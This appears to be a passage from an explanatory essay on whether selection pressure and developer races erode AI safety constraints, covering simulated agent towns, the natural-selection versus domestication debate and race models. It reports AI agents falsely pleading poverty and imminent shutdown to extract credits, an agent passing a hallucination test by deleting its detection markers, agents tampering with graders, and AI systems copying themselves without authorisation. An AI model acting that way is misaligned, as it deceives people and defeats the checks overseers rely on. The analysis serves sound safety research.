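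Claude agents committed few violations, but in their own town they made 18 claims of poverty that the credit records disproved, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent told one neighbour after another that it had no credits left and would shut down without help. In the mixed town, none of the 12 confirmed cases of deception was by a Claude agent. If the other agents had been a bad influence, Claude agents would be expected to lie more there, although two agents had fewer opportunities to lie than ten. An experiment that tracks only theft or only lying may therefore miss a change in the other.

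The evidence from the towns is limited. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general pattern was consistent, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They also mostly used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

### What copying would add

The experiments differ in whether success could change which agents existed:

| Study | What varied | What new agents inherited | Reward | Neutral control | Result |
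|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts | A rewritten prompt | Profit from correct or short answers | Yes | Accuracy rose to 94% or fell to 10% |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies | Advice from the richer half | Wealth | No | Cooperation rose with Claude, fell slightly with GPT-4o |
| Zhou and colleagues | Moral type | The parent's exact type | Survival and children | No | Universal agents lasted in 12 of 20 runs, selfish agents in 4 |
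| Piatti and colleagues | One newcomer's goal | Nothing, as nobody was copied | Harvest | No | Resource lasted in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer |
| Akkil and colleagues | Models | Nothing, as nobody was copied | Energy, credits and influence | No | Claude agents committed three violations among other models and none in their own town |

Rivals did not outcompete the Claude agents in the mixed town. Three agents survived, apparently including both Claude agents, who wrote a letter to welcome a new resident, but no new resident arrived. If Emergence AI had refilled the town with copies of the survivors, the share of Claude agents would have risen from 20 percent to about 67 percent.

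The result would have been different if the company had copied whole towns according to how many residents survived. All ten agents survived to the end in both the Claude town, which had no crimes, and the Gemini town, which had 683, so the company would have copied the two towns equally. It would have eliminated the GPT-5-mini town, where agents committed only two crimes but all died within a week because they did not maintain their energy. Agents needed credits to stay alive and could get them by theft, but the Claude agents survived without stealing.

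## Whether natural selection describes AI development

AI companies retire systems that sell badly and build successors to those that sell well, whereas Emergence AI did not refill its towns. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that the companies' process amounts to natural selection and will favour AI systems that act against human interests. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that the process is closer to dog breeding. The difference matters for safety constraints because breeders, unlike nature, can choose to keep the docile animals.

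### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Even a model trained from scratch inherits its architecture when its developers reuse one that worked.

The next premise is that competition weakens people's control over which systems spread. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has spent a year producing good advertisements from detailed instructions. The company finds it more efficient to simply ask for a new campaign, and later gives the AI a bank account and authority over other AIs. In this scenario, companies that delegate less lose to their competitors. Some companies also loosen their AIs' rules, for instance by replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law".

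Hendrycks draws evidence from the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue followed rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, and large language models picked up abilities that their developers had not expected. At each step, developers gave up some understanding of their systems in return for better performance. This gives the premise some support, but it doesn't show that the systems became more willing to deceive or do harm.

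The last premise is that selection favours selfish traits. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI that puts a person out of work is selfish by this definition, and so is one that helps other AIs but not people. Even a scrupulously honest assistant could be selfish. The broad definition makes the premise easy to accept, but the catastrophic conclusion depends on a narrower claim, that selection favours traits such as deception and power-seeking.

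Hendrycks does argue for the narrower claim. Agents with weaker constraints have more options, and an AI that is hard to remove from a company's operations will tend to stay in use. The mechanisms that make animals and people help each other would not, on this view, extend to AI systems helping people:

- **Reciprocity** lasts only while people have something to offer. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens.
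- **Kin selection** favours relatives, and AI systems will have more in common with each other than with us. Hendrycks states the mathematical condition the wrong way round, but the conclusion follows from the correct version.
- **Group selection** favours groups made up only of AIs once people add nothing to a group, and it makes competition between groups fiercer.
- **Moral reasoning** would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them.

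The points about reciprocity and groups apply to a future in which AI systems no longer need people. At present, people pay for the computers and choose the suppliers. Hendrycks is more hopeful about incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that restrain selfish agents, and presents the danger as the default outcome, which people could still change.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. In their view, Hendrycks uses these minimal conditions to show that selection is happening, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the outcome.

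To separate these cases, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space*. It places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Some populations are textbook cases of natural selection and others are marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without mutating. Boudry and Friederich think AI development differs from the textbook case in several ways:

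| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a large redesign |
| Where traits come from | Parents | Also rivals and earlier systems that are not direct ancestors |
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation | Largely engineers' choices |
| Who selects | Nobody | People who want particular traits |

They regard the last row as the most important, which seems right for safety constraints. The other rows affect how quickly a trait spreads more than whether it is a good one. For example, if a sales prompt works better without its honesty rule, rivals can copy that version as easily as a safer one.

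Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction. People often killed dogs that attacked humans or kept them from breeding, so aggression lowered the dogs' fitness. Even strong competition to reproduce can therefore produce docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are in a similar position, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. In terms of the two-type model, they expect people to remove unconstrained agents faster than the constraint's competitive disadvantage removes constrained ones.

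They do not claim that domesticated AI must be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that developers under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices carry out natural selection rather than replace it. A developer who selects against selfishness may also end up with a less successful product while others build the selfish version.

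Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has sometimes made technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

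### What breeders can see and what pays

Boudry and Friederich say that competition improves safety only under certain conditions, including customers who want safety, strict regulation and liability laws. In air travel, safety affects sales because crashes are public, investigators can usually trace the causes, and the passengers who choose an airline are among those who would die. An AI agent, by contrast, may harm people who aren't its customers, or mislead customers who never find out.

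Customers can even select against a trait they want. Yang and colleagues' simulated buyers usually chose listings with invented features, and the token charge in Pilgrim and colleagues' market nearly eliminated accuracy, although nobody had set out to reward either result. Selection for sales can be deliberate even when its effect on honesty is unintended.

Breeders have long produced traits they did not intend. Boudry and Friederich mention that attempts to breed better potatoes sometimes produced poisonous ones by reactivating a dormant gene. They also recall Darwin's category of "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. Much of AI development may fit this category.

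In *The Resource Frame*, an essay on AI Prospects, Eric Drexler agrees that AI development resembles animal breeding, but warns that selection can produce systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media algorithms have done by maximising engagement. He sees no reason to expect a survival drive by default, because training improves performance on tasks and does not reward a system for staying in existence. Selection for pleasing people could still remove a constraint against telling users what they want to hear, even if no AI system seeks power.

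Foresight also speeds up mistakes. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a population after a change in its environment, when only one agent in 10,000 already behaves in the best way. They count the generations until the population has eliminated 99 percent of the growth it loses through poor behaviour:

| What agents can do | Generations |
|---|---|
| Inherit fixed behaviour | 145 |
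| Also learn, and pass on what they learn | 22 |
| Also try one altered version of themselves per generation | 6.2 |
| Also try ten versions and keep the best | 3.9 |

These figures assume that the test for choosing between versions rewards the right behaviour. If it doesn't, agents converge on the wrong behaviour while their test scores keep improving, and trying more versions only speeds this up. This is a problem for Boudry and Friederich's suggestion that self-improving AI would be less worrying from an evolutionary standpoint because it would direct its own evolution.

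In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because the rare agents that behave correctly leave more copies. But a test that is partly right can delay the correction. In Lo and Zhao's example, the best policy is to take a certain action 60 percent of the time, and most agents start at 40 percent. If the test moves them to 50 percent, the correct agents' growth advantage over them shrinks to a quarter of what it was. By the model's formulas, the correct agents would then take about 450 generations to become half the population, instead of about 114.

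This correction works only where the environment rewards the behaviour people want. In a market where false listings sell better, natural selection would favour the same behaviour as the bad test.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, distinguishes two settings. In a *breeder scenario*, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem scenario*, people lack that control, and selection arises from an open environment.

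Boudry accepts the distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and discusses their examples. Tierra is a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites and then parasites that lived off other parasites, although its programs could not leave the simulation.

The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such systems are moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents are rewritten into new ones.

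Boudry's classification seems right, but it is not very reassuring, because people can control the criteria and still get something they do not want. Lo and Zhao describe a test for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent reports using a tool that it never used. One of the machine's agents earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on to detect this.

Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with farm animals because breeders mostly selected for traits that did not affect human control, such as the taste of milk. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help the systems escape control. Boudry replies that decades of selection for stronger chess programs have not made them harder to control. But in their earlier paper, Boudry and Friederich explain why chess programs are an easy case. A chess program has no conception of what it is or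 how people trained it. They expect developers to build systems that have such a conception, because those systems will be more powerful.

The contrast with animals is also overstated. People have bred dogs for obedience, and *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, acknowledges that breeding made domesticated species more controllable. The important question is whether abler systems tend to be harder to control. If they do, developers who reward both ability and controllability could still lose control, just as candour declined in the earlier example even though customers rewarded it.

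Another objection is that no single breeder controls AI development. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and a criminal for the ability to attack. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, where thousands of people bred crops and dogs for different purposes, and argues that such diversity makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. That may be true, but diversity may not be enough for safety. If one breeder in ten removes a safety constraint, the agents without it may still do most of the harm.

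Boudry also points out that a system bred to attack people reflects its breeder's intentions rather than blind evolution. The safety constraint disappears either way, but if a breeder bred it out, a government has someone to prosecute or regulate.

Once AI systems reproduce without supervision, attempts to eliminate them can make the problem worse, because imperfect controls would leave behind the systems best at evading them, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and even considers it plausible that some systems will eventually escape this way. Boudry thinks the result would be a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

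That precedent depends on the parasite needing its host. In Lo and Zhao's model of human and AI populations, AI systems cannot drive people to extinction if they need human help to recover from failures, because human decline weakens the AI systems too. This limit does not apply to AI systems that can recover by themselves.

### The exchange in PNAS

In *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. They replied on 2 July that breeders who judge AI systems by outward behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures.

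In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that nearly all breeding was done without understanding the mechanism. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Breeders can therefore succeed without that knowledge, but an AI agent, unlike a dog, can be copied and run at a scale where even a rare flaw causes many failures. Suppose an agent fails catastrophically in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such failure. If copies of the agent then perform a million tasks a day, they will fail about ten times a day.

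Ten failures a day would also expose the flaw quickly if people could recognise them. Judging by behaviour is therefore most dangerous when even a single failure is unacceptable or when failures are hard to notice. Developers do not have to rely on behaviour alone. Liu, Fu and Ho located internal features that produce refusals in small models and protected those features during further training.

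AI agents may also work out how people are judging them and deceive them. Boudry and Friederich called this worry nearly circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. But an agent can deceive its evaluators just to get a better score. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

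The two sides also disagree about whether AI systems really deceive. Boudry argues that deception requires something with an interest in the outcome. In Boudry's view, a moth's false eyespots count as deception because they affect how many copies of its genes survive, whereas a deployed language model's future does not depend on whom it fools. This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier argument that AI companies retrain models they find deceiving people. If they do, deception affects which version of a model survives, and a version that deceives without being caught has an advantage.

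Boudry offers companies' responses as evidence that domestication is working, and cites Will Rinehart's claim that models score better on alignment tests over time. Scores would rise if developers were making models safer, but also if they were selecting models that do well on tests. Eicher's simulation produced both outcomes with almost the same scores.

Müller and colleagues address how soon the threat might arrive by pointing to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say that it makes an ecosystem possible. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can also cause harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that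 more nuclear power would have prevented. Boudry still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

Rana and Singh, writing on 10 July, welcomed the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but argued that regulators could not use it without measurable thresholds. They proposed checking a system for five properties. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market shows how the check might work:

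| Property | In the simulated market |
|---|---|
| Creates new agents automatically | Yes, a program replaced bankrupt agents |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes, prompts |
| Varies what it passes on | Yes, Claude rewrote the prompts |
| Is under selection pressure | Yes, from profit |
| Can act on the outside world | No, the agents only answered arithmetic questions |

The check usefully covers the whole system, not only the model, because a company could add these properties to a sales agent one at a time without anyone deciding to create an evolving population. But Rana and Singh's proposed limits are mostly yes-or-no rules, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing on their own. Such rules cannot distinguish a population that would lose a constraint in ten years from one that would lose it in a week.

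### Who decides, on what evidence and how fast

Everyone in this debate agrees that uncontrolled replication is dangerous, but they disagree about how much control people have now. That depends partly on who decides which agents to copy. Companies still choose which models to release, which supports Boudry's view. Below that level, automated systems can already copy and delete agents without human approval, as in *Economy of Minds*. Researchers could measure what share of new agents a person approves, and how often that person rejects an agent that would have made more money. The rejection rate matters because approval gives people little control if competition forces them always to choose the most profitable agent.

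To find out whether domestication can preserve a constraint, researchers would also need to know whether tests of that constraint affect which agents are copied, how many violations the tests miss, and whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test.

The speed of copying determines whether people can correct a mistake in time. Suppose a constraint reduces the number of copies an agent leaves by half a percent per generation, which most tests would miss, and that 90 percent of agents start with it. If the operator copies agents monthly and reviews them every three months, 89.9 percent will still have the constraint at the first review. If the operator copies them hourly, the share will fall to half in about 18 days, and fewer than 2 agents in 10,000 will have the constraint by the first review.

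## Models of developers racing

A company can keep its agents honest by restoring the rule against exaggeration in every new copy, but it may then lose customers to a company without the rule. In race models, developers compete for a prize that goes mostly to whoever finishes first, and each chooses between slower, safe work and faster, unsafe work.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers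 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. If one of n teams lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is above 1. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

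The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, with μ still at 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everybody knows every capability | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, everybody knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

These races are more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. More teams also raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case, extra teams lower the risk because only weak teams give up safety, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

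The teams gain nothing from the risk they take, because in every version the most capable team wins, as it would have if all of them had stayed fully safe. Each team works out what its rivals will do and chooses how much safety to give up in response. Teams don't copy each other in this model either.

### The race as an evolutionary game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models development races between firms and lets successful policies spread. Two firms compete in each race, and the first to complete W development steps wins a prize B, which they share if they tie. In each round, a safe firm takes one step and pays c for precautions, while an unsafe firm takes s > 1 steps and pays nothing. The firms also split a market income of b each round in proportion to their speed. A firm that always works unsafely has a probability p of suffering a setback and losing everything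 it earned. Working unsafely half the time halves that risk.

These are the average earnings per round for firms that stick to one policy:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm earns | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe firm earns | (1 − p)[sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p)[sB/(2W) + b/2] |

The unsafe firm needs only W/s rounds, so winning the whole prize is worth sB/W per round. The full game also includes a chance that the firm's unsafe work is discovered, in which case it earns no income that round. The table leaves this out because it has little effect when the prize is large.

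With values that the paper uses (100 steps, a prize of 10,000, a market income of 4, precautions costing 1, s = 1.5 and p = 0.6), two safe firms earn 51 each per round and two unsafe firms earn 30.8 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 61.0 and its safe rival earns 0.6. Both firms earn more if both are safe than if both are unsafe, but each earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does.

When the prize is large enough, b and c drop out. Measured in units of B/(2W), the table becomes:

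| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe firm earns | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe firm earns | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

Firms earn more when all are unsafe than when all are safe if s(1 − p) > 1, which means

p < 1 − 1/s.

Selection favours unsafe work if it is risk-dominant. Against an even mixture of both policies, that requires 2s(1 − p) + s(1 − p) > 1 + 0, or

p < 1 − 1/(3s).

With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, unsafe work is better for the firms and spreads. Above 78 percent, safe work is better for them and selection favours it. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where every firm would earn more if all worked safely but unsafe work spreads anyway.

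"Selection" here means that firms imitate successful firms. Now and then one firm compares its average earnings with another's, and it adopts the other's policy with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other firm earns and β sets how strongly earnings matter. In the example, if half the firms are safe, safe firms average 25.8 and unsafe firms 45.9. With β at 0.1, a safe firm that looks at an unsafe one copies it 88 percent of the time, while an unsafe firm that looks at a safe one copies it 12 percent of the time.

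Firms in this process learn by copying rivals' policies, and none goes bankrupt. The share of unsafe firms still rises just as it would if they had driven the others out of business. The process also takes many races, so it fits markets where firms release one product after another better than it fits a single race to a decisive invention.

Even when the risk is above 78 percent, an industry that starts out unsafe can get stuck. A firm that is the only one to switch to safety never wins, so it earns almost nothing, while an unsafe firm facing a 90 percent risk still has a 10 percent chance of keeping its half of the prize. At that risk, safe firms do better only once they make up more than about 18 percent of the population. Rare random changes would eventually carry the industry past that point, but this might take longer than the lifetime of any of its companies.

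More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five firms in each race, the lower threshold stays at 33 percent, but the upper one rises to 94 percent because a single unsafe firm is enough to beat all the safe ones.

Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues tried firms that play tit-for-tat, but by the time such a firm responds, its rival has a lasting lead. Retaliation does work in a race so long that the prize hardly matters. With the same market income and precautions, and nobody checking for unsafe work, firms that retaliate hold off unsafe ones at any risk above 25 percent. This includes risks between 25 and 50 percent, where all firms would earn more by working unsafely.

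### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, let safe firms change their rivals' speed. A punishing firm slows down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, and loses some speed itself. Even a crude punishment, in which a safe firm stops an unsafe rival by stopping too, can work. Neither firm wins the prize, and selection favours punishers over unsafe firms throughout the dilemma zone. Once the unsafe firms are gone, safe firms that never punish do as well as punishers, so punishers can dwindle and unsafe firms can return, much as non-checkers let selfish agents back into Chassang's model.

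A rewarding firm speeds up a safe rival at some loss to its own speed. Rewarding firms displace unsafe firms more easily than ordinary safe firms do. But they stay rare, because ordinary safe firms accept the help without giving any and then displace the rewarding firms. If the help adds one step per round to the rival's speed and takes half a step from the rewarding firm's, then by the paper's formula selection favours rewarding firms over unsafe ones when the risk is above 67 percent. The threshold for ordinary safe firms is 78 percent.

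Punishment usually reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards did. However, punishment that set the target back a lot and the punisher only a little also suppressed unsafe work where the risk was below 33 percent and firms would have earned more without the punishment. Rewards did not have this side effect, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when the risk is unknown.

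In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for sanctions that avoid the same side effect. Before a race, two firms can pledge to work safely. The pledge binds them only if both sign, and afterwards the other firm or an outside institution slows down any firm that breaks it. A firm that refuses to sign can work unsafely without penalty. Where the risk was low, firms that refused and worked unsafely took over. In the dilemma zone, unsafe work was less common than with punishment alone. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some firms signed and then broke the pledge.

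The pledge works partly because signers commit before the race starts to working unsafely against any firm that refuses to sign. A refuser therefore gets no head start, whereas a firm that waits for its rival to work unsafely before retaliating has already lost. But signers work safely only against other signers, so where most firms refuse, signers work unsafely too.

### Whether regulation does harm at low risk

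The finding that regulation can do harm is correct within the model. With s at 1.5 and p at 0.2, two unsafe firms earn 61.6 each per round and two safe ones earn 51 each, so a rule forcing both to be safe would reduce their earnings by about 17 percent. But the paper measures social welfare as the firms' average earnings, which leaves out effects on customers and bystanders.

Suppose each setback also costs outsiders H times what the firm loses. Unsafe work is then better for everyone together only when

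p < (1 − 1/s) / (1 + H).

If outsiders lose nine times as much as the firm, the lower threshold falls from 33 to 3.3 percent. The upper threshold stays at 78 percent because firms still imitate whichever firm earns the most. The dilemma zone would then cover most levels of risk.

The 33 percent figure also depends on counting earnings per round. Two unsafe firms compete for the same prize as two safe ones and sometimes lose it, so they earn less per race at almost any level of risk. They earn more per round only because they finish in two-thirds of the time, which makes their prize worth 50 percent more if an equally valuable race follows at once. That assumption might fit a company that releases a new app every few months, but it makes little sense for a race to dominate a whole field, which somebody wins only once. If firms compared earnings per race, safety would be better for both of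 them at almost any level of risk, but unsafe work would spread at any risk below 67 percent.

Delay can still do harm, for example when patients wait longer for a useful product. The model doesn't measure that harm, so its thresholds are a poor guide to how much risk a regulator should accept.

### Who competes with whom

In the basic game, any firm can race and imitate any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places firms on networks, where each firm races and imitates only its neighbours. On a square grid with four neighbours per firm, the results barely changed. In networks where most firms had few links and a few hubs had many, unsafe work became much less common in the dilemma zone, though it did not disappear.

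The hubs tended to work safely in short races. When the researchers made the most connected firms permanently safe, many others followed, and converting less connected firms had less and less effect. In long races with 1,000 firms, making only the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This happened even where the firms would have earned more from unsafe work.

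Hubs probably had this influence because the simulation added up a firm's earnings from all its races. A firm with many links therefore earned more than its neighbours, and they readily copied it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's total by its number of links, the results were nearly the same as without a network. The few companies at the frontier of AI nearly all compete with one another, which resembles the basic game more than a network with hubs. The finding about hubs may fit the wider industry better, where thousands of smaller firms follow a few large ones.

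### Firms that cut a few corners

In the basic game, a firm can be safe always, never, or in response to its rival. Against a safe rival, a firm that is almost always safe would do better than with any of these strategies. With 100 steps and s at 1.5, a firm that works unsafely in just two rounds finishes in 99 rounds, one round before a fully safe rival, and takes the whole prize. Its chance of a setback is 2/99 of p, which is under 2 percent even when p is 90 percent.

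The rival could respond with four unsafe rounds and finish in 98. As long as a little more unsafe work turns a tie into a win, both firms have a reason to keep adding it until they are working as fast as they can. Selection therefore favours safety above 78 percent only because the model makes firms choose between policies this far apart. Armstrong and colleagues let safety take any value. Their teams differ in capability, so a slightly less safe team wins only slightly more often, and teams can settle at an intermediate level of safety.

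### A test on people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short version of the game online. Each participant played a company and raced one other participant. In every round both chose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5, for the following payoffs:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
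|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

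The regressions used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards:

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that the researchers registered before collecting data. The first was that people would choose the safe option more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. The second was that people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict their choices in the race.

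The higher maximum may have made no difference because, under the rules, an occasional unsafe choice raised a player's expected payoff at either maximum. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who chooses unsafe once in nine rounds wins the prize outright. Even at a maximum of 90 percent, this player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and the expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying.

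The researchers added the 10-percent-risk group after seeing that participants did not behave as their original model predicted. In direct comparisons, this group made more unsafe choices than the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10-percent-risk group and 23 percent of the 60-percent-risk group.

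After their planned predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data for other patterns. They found that people chose unsafe more often after their rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival's last choice was unsafe. In the regression they had planned, which allows each pair its own baseline, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

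The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe next. This effect was statistically significant in one of the two most detailed regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the pattern slightly reversed, so a player who was behind was slightly less likely to choose unsafe next. Unsafe choices in the first round were also associated with more unsafe choices later, though this association weakened once the researchers accounted for what happened in between.

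These associations come from a search through the data, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as causes. A new experiment could test whether they are causal by having a computer play the rival and choose at random when to be unsafe. Every participant in the original experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show how much unsafe work competition adds. The new experiment could address this by including people who race against a clock instead of a rival.

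The researchers also compared the choices with an evolutionary model of four strategies. The model fitted best when earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread and random changes were frequent. With strong selection, it predicts that different strategies dominate at 60 and 90 percent, but people chose the unsafe option about equally often at both. The fit is little evidence that selection explains their behaviour.

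### Shared disasters

In the basic race game, a setback hurts only the firm that took the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A firm's own precautions therefore protect it less, because it also suffers from its rivals' mistakes.

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a setback also wipes out some or all of the other firm's earnings. With a large prize, neither threshold moves, because a safe firm that has lost to an unsafe one has little left to lose (0.6 per round in the example). A real catastrophe could also destroy the firm's other business and kill its staff, but the test doesn't include those losses. In very long races, where market income is the only income, sharing the damage made unsafe work more common.

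A shared risk of disaster can also change the kind of problem firms face. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that create such a risk as they advance the technology, and finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. In Han and colleagues' example, by contrast, a firm would cut corners even if it knew its rival was acting safely. If each firm would stop once it was sure the others would too, the main obstacle is verification. When firms cannot observe one another well, the model becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others give up first.

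This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so a leader knows when it has to cut safety. Firms that want to stop together instead need to know what their rivals are doing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much a common rule might reduce the risk of catastrophe for three AI laboratories that share the same danger. It assumes a 75 percent chance that racing at full speed leads to catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule lowers that chance to 5.8 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on the assumed starting risk.

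In the same model, racing makes a laboratory less willing to delay. With the 75 percent figure, a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger 33 times as much as a common rule would require. With the 25 percent figure, the delay must reduce the danger 6.9 times as much.

### Unknown risk

In all these models, the risk has a definite value. Han notes that data for estimating it are usually scarce early in a technology's development, so a regulator may not know whether a race is in the dilemma zone. Voluntary pledges are meant to avoid this problem by letting firms decide for themselves whether to sign. But the firms in the model imitate one another based on true average earnings, which already include the effects of every setback, so they behave as if they knew the risk.

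Real firms see a rival's lead first and its setbacks later, if at all. In the example with a 60 percent risk, an unsafe firm racing a safe one earns 61 per round on average, but until something goes wrong it appears to earn 152. Firms that copy rivals' visible success will therefore take up unsafe work even where the model predicts that safe work would spread.

Waiting for evidence does not solve the problem when setbacks are rare. If each unsafe project has a 10 percent chance of a setback, ten in a row will all succeed about 35 percent of the time. Developers who saw that record could easily conclude that unsafe work is harmless, even though a 10 percent risk is three times the acceptable level in the example where outsiders lose nine times as much as the firm.

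## Whether safety commitments survive competition between organisations

Race models predict that companies will give up precautions when their rivals do. AI developers have only a short track record to check this against, so evidence from other industries helps.

Safety commitments can become less common among companies in three ways, which roughly match the three routes for agents. Managers may drop a commitment under pressure, they may imitate a rival that lacks it, or companies that keep it may fail while others take their customers. Only the third is replacement, so a company that loosened its policy and stayed in business is not an example of it, however competitive its market.

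### Experiments and car inspections

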